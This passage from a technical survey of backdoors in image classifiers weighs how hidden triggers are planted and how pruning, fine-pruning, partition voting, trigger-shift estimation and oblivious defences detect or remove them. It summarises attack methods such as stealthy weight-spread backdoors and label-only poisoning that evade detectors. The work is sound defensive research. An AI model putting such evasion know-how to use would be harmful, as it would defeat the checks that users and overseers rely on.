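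The experiments are limited too. All three detectors search for a trigger, and none analyses the weights statistically, as Exness and IUB did in the evasive-trojans contest. Choudhary and colleagues write that their tests illustrate the theorem and do not establish it. They did not build a detector for their attack, reasoning that the theorem already covers every efficient detector. That reasoning does not hold for models that fail one of the theorem's premises.

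Accuracy alone may expose some of these models. Over ten runs, clean ResNet-18 models scored 86.8% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the noisy copies scored about the same. Backdoored models scored 78.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, rejecting every model below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored models and almost none of the clean ones. This test's advantage would be about 0.9, far higher than that of any of the three detectors.

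To apply the rule, the defender would have to know how accurate a model without a backdoor should be, which is easy for a standard benchmark but harder for a new task. The rule would also be of little use against the ViT models, whose accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 1.4 points. These models are the strongest evidence that a trained classifier can contain a working backdoor, pass existing detectors and keep close to normal accuracy.

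### When the defender sees the trigger

In all these games, the tester has to judge a model without seeing a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a game that is more favourable to the defender:

1. The attacker chooses a clean model f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input x* from that distribution to be the trigger.
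3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* that gives a different answer from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to decide which.

The defender has full access to the model and judges one input at a time, as STRIP does. The attacker cannot choose the trigger and must choose the clean model before learning what it is. Without these limits on the attacker, detection can be impossible even for very simple models. Suppose each model answers "yes" to exactly one input. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose a clean model that says "yes" to it and a "backdoored" one that says "yes" to some other random input. Whether given the clean model or the backdoored one, the defender would see a model of the same kind and an input to which it answers "no".

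Under these rules, the defender can use machine learning to check an input. They run the suspect model on random inputs, learn its normal behaviour from the outputs, and predict its output on the input being checked. If the actual output differs from the prediction, they flag the input. The defender doesn't need correct labels, because they learn from the model's own outputs.

How well this works depends on the VC dimension D of the class of possible models, a measure of how flexible the class is. D is the size of the largest set of inputs on which models in the class can give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. A known method that learns from about m examples makes a wrong prediction with probability at most D/m. More examples improve the prediction, but they also raise the chance that the backdoored model misbehaves on at least one of them. That chance is at most about mε.

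Suppose that D is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. With 100,000 examples, the prediction is wrong at most 1% of the time, and the chance of including a bad example is at most 10%. The defender can repeat the procedure with new examples and take a majority vote, which removes most of the errors caused by unlucky samples. Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a defender with unlimited computing power, the highest achievable probability of winning is

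max(½, 1 − Θ(Dε))

The Θ means that the defender's chance of losing is proportional to Dε, up to constant factors. Detection is therefore reliable when the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in D. If it affects more, the class is flexible enough that a model with one changed answer looks just as plausible as the original, and the attacker can exploit this.

If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of models from examples, a defender with limited computing power can defend that class. Some other classes also have an efficient defence, even though they are hard to learn. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly random inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once.

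But Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation and some standard cryptography are possible. Neural networks can imitate any such circuit, so the same limit applies to networks in general. Networks produced by ordinary training may be easier to defend, but the theorem does not show whether they are. The game also leaves out many real attacks, because the attacker can choose the trigger, such as a yellow square or a valid signature, and it need not resemble an ordinary input.

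Learnability also limits attackers who can only poison the training data, and Kaneko shows that a secret key like the one in the signature construction does not help them. A key in the input would be visible to the defender, and a key in the weights could only have come from the labels of the poisoned examples. The constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this limit because the attacker inserts the secret through the random numbers or directly into the weights. An attacker who wants to protect the trigger rule cryptographically must therefore control the training process or the finished model.

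## The trade-off between stealth and attack strength

In several of the experiments so far, attackers paid for stealth. Adap-Blend worked less often as Qi and colleagues made it harder to find, and the ResNet-18 models of Choudhary and colleagues lost seven to nine points of clean accuracy. These results suggest a general argument with two premises:

1. A stronger backdoor needs a larger change to the training data, the trigger or the weights.
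2. A larger change is easier to notice.

If both are true, an attacker can gain stealth only by giving up attack strength. But the argument also assumes that the defender examines what the attacker changed. An attacker who poisons fewer images and compensates with a bolder trigger changes the data less and the input more. A defender who checks only the data will find this attack harder to notice, even though it is just as strong.

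### How much the backdoor adds

Eggen and colleagues measured attack success on clean models as well as backdoored ones, which makes their study a useful test case. They used ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. A network that distinguishes ships from trucks has a direction in its activations that separates the two. The attack strengthens that direction in the last layer of a trained network. Adding a faint computed pattern to a picture of a ship then pushes the activations towards "truck". The attacker does not need the full training set or a new architecture.

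A clean network has the same direction, so the pattern may fool it too. The difference between the pattern's success rates on the backdoored and clean networks is the backdoor's contribution. The table shows five of the 16 combinations of network and class pair, with success rates measured only on images from the source class.

| Network and class pair | Attack success, clean model | Attack success, backdoored model | Clean accuracy, before and after |
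|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18: basophil to eosinophil (white blood cells) | 19% | 96% | 98% / 98% |
| ResNet-18: ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 94% / 91% |
| ResNet-18: background to debris (tissue slides) | 53% | 85% | 93% / 84% |
| ViT: basophil to eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 99% / 99% |
| ViT: fat to background (tissue slides) | 96% | 100% | 94% / 94% |

In the last row, the pattern acted almost entirely as an adversarial example: it already fooled the clean network 96% of the time, and the backdoor raised that to 100%. Over all 16 combinations, the triggers succeeded 93% of the time on backdoored models and 53% on clean ones, so the backdoors account for about 40 percentage points on average. The clean-model figure for background to debris is especially uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 83%.

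Eggen and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as negligible, which is fair for ViT, where it averaged 0.4 points. ResNet-18 lost about 4 points on average and 9 in the worst case. Choudhary and colleagues found a similar gap between the two architectures. Eggen and colleagues' comparison is not quite equal, because they multiplied the trigger pattern by 2 for ViT and by 0.5 for ResNet-18.

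With the same setting for the strength of the weight change throughout, the backdoor did not reduce clean accuracy on blood cells but reduced it by nine points on tissue slides, where the attack was also weaker. The loss of clean accuracy therefore depends heavily on the task, and a larger loss does not guarantee a stronger attack.

### Where the price starts to rise

For a single task, the trade-off is easier to see. Eggen and colleagues varied the strength of the weight change on ResNet-18, using basophils and eosinophils:

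| Strength of weight change | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.025 | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| 0.05 | 94.0% | 98.2% |
| 0.1 | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 98.6% | 97.4% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 92.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 80.7% |

The first premise holds throughout the table, since every gain in success took a larger change. The second premise fails, at least for a defender who measures accuracy, because increasing the strength from 0.01 to 0.1 raised the success rate by 73 points without reducing accuracy. Another tenfold increase added three points and lowered accuracy by 17.5 points, so an attacker can stop at 0.1.

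The attack also succeeded less often when the trigger was less visible. Eggen and colleagues controlled visibility with a penalty on the size of the trigger pattern. The attack always succeeded with no penalty, and it succeeded 96% of the time with a penalty of 15, the value in their main experiment. The rate fell to 79% at 25 and 35% at 30. They did not report how often each of these patterns fools the clean model, so part of the success at low penalties may come from patterns strong enough to fool a model that has no backdoor.

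Both sweeps used a class pair for which the backdoor barely reduced accuracy. On tissue slides, the standard strength already lowered accuracy by nine points, so the decline presumably starts at a much lower strength there.

### Defences with a five-point limit

Eggen and colleagues also tried to disable the backdoors by pruning weights, clipping the largest ones and adding random noise. They aimed to stop applying each defence once clean accuracy had fallen by about five points, although some pruned models lost more. They conclude that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable.

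That conclusion is too strong if we compare the defended models with clean ones. One backdoor made a ResNet-18 classify erythroblasts (immature red blood cells) as basophils. Its trigger succeeded 49% of the time on the clean model and 90% on the backdoored one. Clipping reduced the backdoored model's rate to 54% and lowered its clean accuracy only from 97% to 96%. Another backdoor made a model classify lymphocytes as debris. Its trigger succeeded 27% of the time on the clean model, 88% on the backdoored one and 35% after clipping, which lowered clean accuracy from 87% to 84%. Assuming that clipping does not change how the trigger affects a clean model, it removed almost nine tenths of the increase in success rate that each backdoor had caused.

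Elsewhere the same defence barely worked, reducing the success of the ship-to-truck backdoor from 93% to 92%. Pruning even raised the success of the lymphocyte backdoor from 88% to 99%.

Neural Cleanse found none of the 16 backdoors, but this is weak evidence of stealth because each trigger was made for one source class, and the default search misses most backdoors of that kind. SmoothInv, which reconstructs a trigger from noisy copies of a single image, found triggers for wrong classes about as easily as for the right one.

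Eggen and colleagues' claim of undetectability is a conjecture. They imagine a defender who has one set of weights and must decide whether it came from honest training. Goldwasser and colleagues could prove that a similar problem is hard because both their honest weights and their secret direction were random. Here nobody knows the distribution of honest weights, and the defender can estimate the direction because it separates two classes. Eggen and colleagues argue that detection is still impractical, since trained networks naturally have strong directions like this and a detector would raise many false alarms.

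The conjecture is plausible, but they did not test it with a detector that analyses weights statistically, the approach that exposed the NJUST networks in the evasive-trojans contest. They say the weight change should be small for the conjecture to hold, but give no safe range. They also assume a defender who has no clean model and cannot train one. A defender who knew what accuracy to expect on tissue slides could notice a nine-point loss without statistical analysis.

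### Spare capacity

Theoretical work helps to explain why some backdoors don't reduce clean accuracy. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) define memorisation capacity, a measure of how much a type of model can memorise about inputs that never occur in clean data. It is the largest number of separate groups of such inputs to which the model can give any combination of labels while still classifying all the clean data correctly.

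A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If the corner pixel is black (zero) in every clean image, its weight never affects the output on those images. An attacker can therefore make that weight as large as they like, so that a bright corner determines the answer, without changing clean accuracy.

More generally, if each input has d numbers but the clean data vary in only s independent directions, a linear classifier's capacity is at least d − s. For example, if the inputs have 784 pixels and the clean data vary in 600 directions, the classifier can hold at least 184 backdoors at once. The capacity is zero if the clean data fill a convex region, because any shift of the classifier's boundary would then misclassify some clean inputs.

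Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor is possible if and only if the capacity for the available triggers is at least one. Their proof covers two-class problems and a learner that fits its training data perfectly. In this setting, the number of poisoned examples that is enough for an attack to fail at most a fraction ε of the time is proportional to

(D + log(1/δ)) ÷ ε

where D is the VC dimension of the models and δ is the chance that the attack goes wrong because of an unlucky sample. Halving the failure rate doubles this number, which agrees with the first premise. But the number of clean examples does not appear in the formula. As the clean data set grows, the same handful of poisoned examples becomes a vanishing share of it. This fits the face recognition attack of Chen and colleagues, who needed only about 50 images among 600,000.

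Manoj and Blum also describe a case in which the attacker cannot avoid the trade-off. The defender knows the possible triggers and trains a model to give the right answer even when any of them is present. If there is little poison, the training succeeds and the backdoor does not work, but if there is a lot, the model cannot fit the mislabelled examples and the high training error reveals the attack. In a trial on handwritten digits, this error rose with the poison rate. The defence is not attack-independent, because it needs a list of possible triggers, and the training may take an impractical amount of computation.

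### Small triggers in unused directions

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, derive how the poison rate and the size of the trigger affect both kinds of error. Their attacker adds the same trigger, a fixed list of numbers, to a share ρ of the training inputs and gives them the target label. If the trigger is long enough, then

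error on clean inputs ≤ r/(1 − ρ) + C(h/(1 − ρ))^α

error on triggered inputs ≤ r/ρ + C(h/ρ)^α

Here r is the model's error on the poisoned data as a whole, and C and α depend on how one measures error. The overlap h is the probability that, along the trigger's direction, a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average. If two classes have different overlaps, h is the larger one.

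The formulas give the expected trade-off for the poison rate ρ. Raising ρ from 1% to 20% reduces the factor 1/ρ from 100 to 5, so the attack becomes much more reliable. It also raises the factor 1/(1 − ρ) from 1.01 to 1.25, so clean accuracy may fall.

The two bounds show no such conflict for the size of the trigger. Suppose that clean data are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in the trigger's direction. A trigger of length 8 gives h ≈ 4.6%, and one of length 12 gives h ≈ 0.3%. The longer trigger lowers both bounds. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, doubling the pixel value of a square patch from 15 to 30 (out of 255) raised the attack success rate from 87% to 99% and clean accuracy from 90% to 93%. The only drawback for the attacker was that the trigger became more visible.

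The trigger's direction matters as much as its length. If clean data have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1 in that direction, a trigger of length 8 gives h ≈ 0.006%. The best direction for an attacker is therefore the one in which clean data vary least. For normally distributed data, Wang and colleagues show that the necessary trigger length grows with the square root of ln n, where n is the number of training examples. Increasing n from a thousand to a million multiplies the necessary length by only about 1.4.

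If clean data do not vary in some direction, such as a corner pixel that is always black, any trigger in that direction works, however small. This result describes what happens as the training set grows, so it does not guarantee that a particular network will learn a particular faint trigger. But it does contradict the first premise with respect to trigger size.

A trigger that is too small to see can still be easy to detect statistically. Even a barely visible grey corner pixel never occurs in clean data, so clean and triggered images are as different as possible by the total variation distance that Pichler and colleagues use. A defender who knows where to look needs only to check that pixel. Wang and colleagues themselves conclude that attacks succeed by separating triggered data from clean data. The second premise therefore depends on how the defender measures a change.

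### Strength as a sign

Khaddaj and colleagues' defence uses attack strength itself to detect poisoned examples. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, the one for which an extra example changes the model's output most. They tested this assumption in eight attacks on CIFAR-10. In seven, the measured effect of the trigger separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUROC of at least 97%. In the eighth, which had a poison rate of 5%, the AUROC was only 60.9%.

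The backdoor in that case was too strong for the test to detect. Khaddaj and colleagues measured strength by training models on random halves of the data. Each half contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough to teach the backdoor completely, so one more image made no difference and the trigger appeared to have no strength. When each model was trained on only 30% of the data, the score rose to 99.3%. Activation clustering also fails when poison fills half of a class. In both cases, more poison made the attack harder to detect until the defender adjusted the test.

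The practical version of the defence, which has no advance information about which examples are poisoned, also shows no simple link between attack strength and detection. It scored 93.4% against the weakest attack, where the model still classified 75.6% of triggered images correctly, and 80.2% against the strongest, where the model classified only 10.7% correctly. The two attacks differed in other ways too, including whether the poisoned images had correct labels, so this is not a controlled comparison.

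Removing the most suspicious images and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images to at least 83% in all eight cases and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

### Hidden in one place, exposed in another

In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 attacks against 17 defences to see whether a backdoor that is stealthy in one place is also stealthy in the others. The three places are the input, the activations (which they call feature space) and the weights.

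WaNet's slight warping is almost invisible, and it defeats searches for a small patch. But it produces activations that are easy to separate from clean ones, which helps explain why FeatureRE caught 18 of 20 WaNet models. Xu, Liu and colleagues note that attacks with invisible triggers can stand out more in the activations than attacks with visible ones. They suspect that a trigger that changes few pixels needs a stronger effect inside the network to succeed. If so, making the trigger less visible moves the change from the image to the activations without reducing the total.

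Adap-Blend's poisoned images produce activations similar to those of clean images, but a person can see the trigger pattern. Xu, Liu and colleagues add that recent removal methods can eliminate the backdoor completely.

Most of the 12 attacks concentrated the backdoor in the weights of a few prominent neurons. Defences that prune or retrain such neurons could easily disable it, even when the attacker had controlled the training. An attacker who hides the trigger and the activations but ignores the weights is therefore still vulnerable to these defences.

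Xu, Liu and colleagues designed the Grond attack to be stealthy in all three places. Its trigger is a faint adversarial perturbation, and its training method spreads the backdoor across many neurons. They report that it outperformed all 12 other attacks against four pruning and five fine-tuning defences on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and a 200-class part of ImageNet. It also resisted five detectors that examine models and two that examine inputs. Adding the same training method to other attacks made most of them harder to remove.

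Grond is the best evidence here that an attack can gain stealth in one place without losing it in another. Its main drawback is that the attacker has to control the training and supply the finished model. Its trigger also raises the question of how often an adversarial perturbation would fool a clean model, which Eggen and colleagues answered for their own attack. Tajalli and colleagues found that Grond was the stealthiest attack in the weights, but not in the image or the activations.

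### A backdoor from 45 wrong labels

An attack that changes no training images poses the most direct challenge to the first premise. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is a dishonest annotator who can only mislabel images. The trigger is a variation that already occurs in the data, usually in colour, or in stroke thickness for handwritten digits.

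Earlier attacks of this kind traded clean accuracy for attack success. Clean test images often share features with the mislabelled training images, so a model that learns the backdoor misclassifies some clean images too. Averaged over six data sets, an older attack called FLIP often had to reduce clean accuracy by more than eight points to succeed even half the time.

Xu and colleagues searched for a variation that a network learns from very few examples and that interferes little with the ordinary task. The table gives their results. They calculate the poison rate as a share of the images outside the target class, so a rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10 means 45 poisoned images.

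| Poison rate | Wrong labels, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Wrong labels, CIFAR-100 | Attack success, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 45 | 98.5% | about 50 | 45.9% |
| 0.5% | 225 | 100% | about 250 | 92.1% |
| 1% | 450 | 100% | 495 | 96.7% |

They report that at the lowest poisoning rate, clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points on average and by at most 0.5 points in any class. The loss may be larger at higher rates. They report 93.9% accuracy for a clean CIFAR-10 model in one experiment and 92.6% for a model with 1% poison in another. If the two are comparable, the loss is 1.3 points, whereas they report less than half a point.

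The attack reduces the trade-off between stealth and strength but does not remove it. On CIFAR-10, a tiny change to the data was enough for a strong backdoor. On CIFAR-100, cutting the poison rate from 0.5% to 0.1% halved the success rate.

The attack also shifts some of the difficulty to making the trigger. To use the backdoor, the attacker must run each image through a generative network that exaggerates the chosen variation across the whole picture, and the network requires the image's true class. Training this network took up to two hours on an A100 and required access to the training data. With access to only 10% of the training set, the attack still succeeded 90.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, but only 68.2% on CIFAR-100. Xu and colleagues do not report how often the altered images fool a clean model. If the variation is exaggerated equally at every poison rate, the CIFAR-100 result at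 a 0.1% poison rate implies that the altered images fool a clean model at most about 46% of the time on that dataset. The CIFAR-10 results set no useful limit.

Wrong labels are easiest to look for before training, but few defences work at that stage. In Abad and colleagues' review, nearly 60% of defences work on finished models, 33% work during training, and less than 5% either work before training or combine stages. CleanLab, a tool for finding labelling errors, did not isolate the 1% of images that Xu and colleagues had mislabelled, because the model was at least as confident about them as about many clean images.

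Neural Cleanse and STRIP also failed to distinguish the backdoor from normal behaviour. Against nine newer defences on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 87% of the time on average, compared with 11% for a *BadNets* patch and 36% for WaNet.

Two defences that had 2,500 clean images did much better. FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that shrinks unusually large weights, cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 1.8% and left clean accuracy at 92.7%. SAU, which retrains the model on adversarial examples, cut the success rate to 5.4%. On CIFAR-100, DBD cut the success rate to 1.3%, though clean accuracy fell from 70.1% to 62.1%. DBD begins by training without any labels, so the 495 wrong labels don't affect what the network learns at that stage.

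## Removing a backdoor without finding it

FT-SAM almost disabled the backdoor made from wrong labels, although Neural Cleanse and STRIP had not detected it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removal without detection to washing your hands, which people do without first checking for germs and which does no harm if their hands are already clean.

Removal matters most for undetectable backdoors. The proofs of undetectability do not show that such a backdoor still works after someone changes the model or how they use it. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues also includes a way to "immunize" a model against backdoors when it is used.

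A removal method must preserve clean accuracy and also use far fewer resources than training a new model, since a defender with enough resources to train a new model could discard the suspect one.

### Fine-tuning and fine-pruning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more, here on clean data. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) tested fine-tuning and pruning on backdoored models that recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs.

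Pruning relies on the observation in *BadNets* that triggers activate neurons that clean inputs leave idle. The defender runs clean inputs through the model, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. This has three phases:

1. The first neurons to go are idle on all inputs, so nothing changes.
2. The next ones respond only to the trigger, so the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds.
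3. The rest do ordinary work, so clean accuracy falls.

The defender sees only clean accuracy and can't tell when the second phase ends, so they keep pruning until accuracy starts to drop. In the three models, the backdoor no longer worked well once the defender had deleted 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. When the defender limited the loss of accuracy to about 4%, pruning cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs.

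An attacker who expects pruning can make the backdoor use the same neurons as the ordinary task. Liu and colleagues built such models, and pruning failed against them. In face recognition, clean accuracy had already fallen below 23% by the time the attack success rate dropped. In speech recognition, reducing the success rate to 13% came with a 55% drop in clean accuracy.

Fine-tuning on clean data may leave backdoor neurons unchanged, because gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if some training input activates it. Fine-pruning deletes the neurons that stay idle on clean data and then fine-tunes the rest. The table shows clean accuracy and attack success rate.

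| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attack | 97.8% / 100% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
| Speech, ordinary attack | 99.0% / 77.0% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 2.0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary attack | 84.9% / 99.1% | 85.7% / 92.1% | 87.3% / 28.8% |
| Faces, attack designed for pruning | 97.4% / 99.8% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.7% / 0% |
| Speech, attack designed for pruning | 98.8% / 78.0% | 98.8% / 52.0% | 98.6% / 0% |
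| Traffic signs, attack designed for pruning | 82.0% / 89.9% | 87.2% / 41.9% | 87.4% / 36.6% |

Fine-pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points. It was least effective at removing the backdoor on traffic signs, where the attacker had an easier goal because any wrong answer would do.

The idle-neuron explanation does not fit every result. Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning alone should work against the attack designed to survive pruning, because that backdoor uses active neurons. On speech, however, that attack still succeeded 52% of the time after fine-tuning, more often than the ordinary attack did.

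Fine-tuning took minutes on these networks, while training AlexNet, the speech network, from scratch can take days. But fine-pruning isn't guaranteed to remove the backdoor. The attacker chooses the weights from which fine-tuning starts, and may find weights that lead to another accurate model with the backdoor intact. Liu and colleagues suggest adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly destroy the backdoor, but it would also destroy everything else the network had learned, so fine-tuning would amount to training from scratch.

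Later attacks such as Grond confirmed the concern by resisting both pruning and fine-tuning.

### Estimating the trigger's effect

Pruning would be more precise if the defender knew how much the trigger changes each neuron's activation, a quantity called the trigger-activated change. Measuring it requires the trigger, but *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from the model's weights and a small set of clean data.

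For each class k, their method looks for the shortest shift s in the last hidden layer that moves every clean image into that class. If aᵢ is the list of activations for image i, and w_k is the list of weights that the final layer uses to score class k, the method minimises

½|s|², subject to (w_k − w_j)·(s + aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every image i

Neural Cleanse addresses much the same problem in pixels, where it can only search for an answer. Here an exact solution is possible because the final layer only multiplies and adds. For each rival class, only the image furthest behind matters, so 1,000 images and ten classes give nine conditions instead of 9,000. With a single rival, the calculation is one division. If the worst image is 6 points behind and w_k − w_j has length 2, the shortest shift has length 6/2 = 3.

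The defender suspects that a class with an unusually short shift is the target, and fine-tunes the model to label clean images correctly even with that shift added. Iwahana and colleagues report that this kept clean accuracy high and removed backdoors better than existing methods on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes.

Like LMR, the method has to guess the target class, so it still involves some detection. A backdoor with many target classes could make short shifts look normal, as it does for Neural Cleanse. The proof that a suitable shift exists also requires the layer to have more activations than there are rival classes. A ResNet-18 has 512 activations there, enough for CIFAR-10's nine rivals but too few for ImageNet's 999. A suitable shift may still exist for ImageNet, but the proof does not guarantee one.

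### Voting across separate training sets

A defender who controls training can limit the effect of poisoned data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example's content, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. Adding or removing one example therefore changes one part, one model and at most one vote. The defence works with any learning method that always produces the same model from the same data.

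Suppose that 50 models vote on a picture. "Stop" gets 35 votes, "speed limit" gets 10, and the other five go elsewhere. The most that one poisoned example can do is move a vote from "stop" to "speed limit". After 12 such moves the score is 23 to 22, and "stop" still wins. A thirteenth could reverse the result. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer is safe against

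(n₁ − n₂ − τ) ÷ 2, rounded down,

added or removed examples, where τ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, and can affect two models, so in this case the guarantee covers 12 added images but only six altered ones.

The guarantee applies to each input separately, including inputs with triggers, and ensures that the models give the same answer they would have given without the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this stops a backdoor only if the trigger does not also fool models trained on clean data.

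Accuracy is lower because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of added or removed examples at which half the test images still have a correct and guaranteed answer.

| Data set | Models | Clean accuracy | Examples tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
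| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |

With 50 models on CIFAR-10, each model trains on about 1,000 images and is right only 56% of the time. Voting raises accuracy to 70%, which is still more than 20 points below an ordinary network, but half the test images are guaranteed to be safe from nine poisoned examples among 50,000. Qi and colleagues used 150 mislabelled images in their attacks. The guarantee does not cover a tenth example, which might or might not succeed.

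The method does much better if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and use labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated up to 392 wrong labels on half of the test images. Xu and colleagues' clean-image attack needed only 45 wrong labels there, well within that limit. However, Levine and Feizi measured the votes on ordinary test images, and the votes on images with an exaggerated colour might be closer.

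There may not be much room to improve on voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoned data any defence can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of this limit, provided the models need as little data as possible to learn.

### Correct answers from a model with a backdoor

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose a method, which they call oblivious defence, that gives a guarantee to defenders who can only query the model. It works for tasks where the correct answers to different inputs are related in a known way.

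Take a task where the correct answer is 3x + 5, with arithmetic that wraps around at 101, as hours do at 12. The defender knows that the rule is a straight line but not the numbers 3 and 5. The suspect model is right on at least five sixths of all inputs. For x = 10, however, the attacker has made it answer 90 instead of 35. To find the answer for 10:

1. The defender picks a random number b, say 7.
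2. They ask the model about 10 + b = 17 and 10 + 2b = 24, and it answers 56 and 77.
3. On a straight line, the answer for 10 must be 2 × 56 − 77 = 35.

The defender never relies on the model's answer for 10. Each query on its own is a completely random input, so the attacker cannot make the model fail on these queries in particular. Each answer is wrong with probability at most 1/6, so both answers are right at least two thirds of the time. If the defender repeats the procedure 101 times and takes the most common result, the chance of an error is below one in 1,000.

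In *Lecture 17*, notes from an MIT course, Alam and Saalmann (2026) describe the same method for polynomials. For a polynomial of degree d, each repetition queries the model at d + 1 points on a random line through the input, and the model may be wrong on at most one input in 3(d + 1). The method is most useful when there are many variables. Learning a linear rule with 1,000 variables from scratch takes about 1,000 examples, while each repetition of this method takes two queries.

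Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define success without mentioning triggers at all. The defender's answers must be practically the same as those of a clean model chosen independently of the suspect one. The attacker's choices then have almost no influence on the result, whatever kind of backdoor they planted. The paper proves this for several families of tasks:

| Correct answers are close to | What the defender gets | Requirements and cost |
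|---|---|---|
| yes-or-no rules dominated by a few strong patterns, such as shallow decision trees | a complete clean model | queries and some labelled examples |
| a linear function of n numbers | one clean answer at a time | queries only, and no more of them as n grows; errors can grow about 20n times |
| a polynomial of degree d in n numbers | one clean answer at a time | errors can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d |

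The growth of errors is a serious restriction. For a defender to get answers correct to within 1 unit on a linear task with 100 variables, the suspect model must be correct to within 1/2,000 of a unit on nearly all inputs. A second method for linear tasks reduces this growth and prevents an attacker from biasing the answers in one direction, but it assumes that the noise in the true data is harmless.

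Choosing the random queries is also harder with real numbers. In a 100-dimensional ball, the region within half the radius of the centre contains only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume, so an attacker could corrupt all of it without measurable loss of accuracy. If a defender wanted the answer at the centre and chose points evenly along a line through it, half of those points would fall in the corrupted region. The paper's method therefore makes points near the centre as rare on the line as they are in the ball.

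For this approach to work, the suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a number of labelled examples proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the error they allow. The task must also belong to one of the families above, and its inputs must follow a known distribution. The defender usually has to assume both. Nobody has shown that labelling photographs is such a task. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary, and Alam and Saalmann leave open how well the approach works in practice and whether natural language has any suitable structure.

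Randomised smoothing, a more familiar defence, needs less structure. It runs the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. But these copies are all near the original input, so an attacker can defeat the defence by corrupting the model throughout that neighbourhood.

### Does a correct answer reveal the attack?

If a defender can recover the right answer, they can compare it with the model's answer. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study when this comparison exposes a malicious input. In their setting, the trainer is honest and the attacker only supplies inputs. Defence by detection must flag any input the model gets wrong, while defence by mitigation must either flag it or answer it correctly.

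For classification, it has been proved that detection is possible exactly when mitigation is. A defender who can detect bad inputs can flag those and return the model's answer on the rest, which counts as mitigation. If a defender can mitigate, they can detect bad inputs by flagging every input on which the corrected answer differs from the model's. Each input has only one right answer, so a difference means the model was wrong.

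The second argument fails for tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as writing text, because two good answers can differ. Gluch and Goldwasser construct such a task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not, under several cryptographic assumptions. Mitigation needs a number of new examples proportional to the square root of the number used in training, so a model trained on a million examples would need something like a thousand. Detection remains impossible even with far more data than training used. The task is artificial, built from encrypted puzzles of increasing difficulty, so the result doesn't prove that mitigation is easier than detection for ordinary text generation.

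Gluch and Goldwasser say that the equivalence is not clear when the trainer is malicious, as with most backdoors. Comparing the model's answer with the corrected one could still be useful in an oblivious defence, because a large difference marks the input as suspicious. This does not contradict the proofs of undetectability, in which the tester never sees a triggered input. A large difference also doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, since models without backdoors make mistakes too.

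### Backdoors that come back

Fine-tuning and pruning have no such guarantees, and researchers usually judge them by the attack success rate afterwards. A low rate shows that the original trigger no longer works, but the model may still contain most of what it learned about the trigger.

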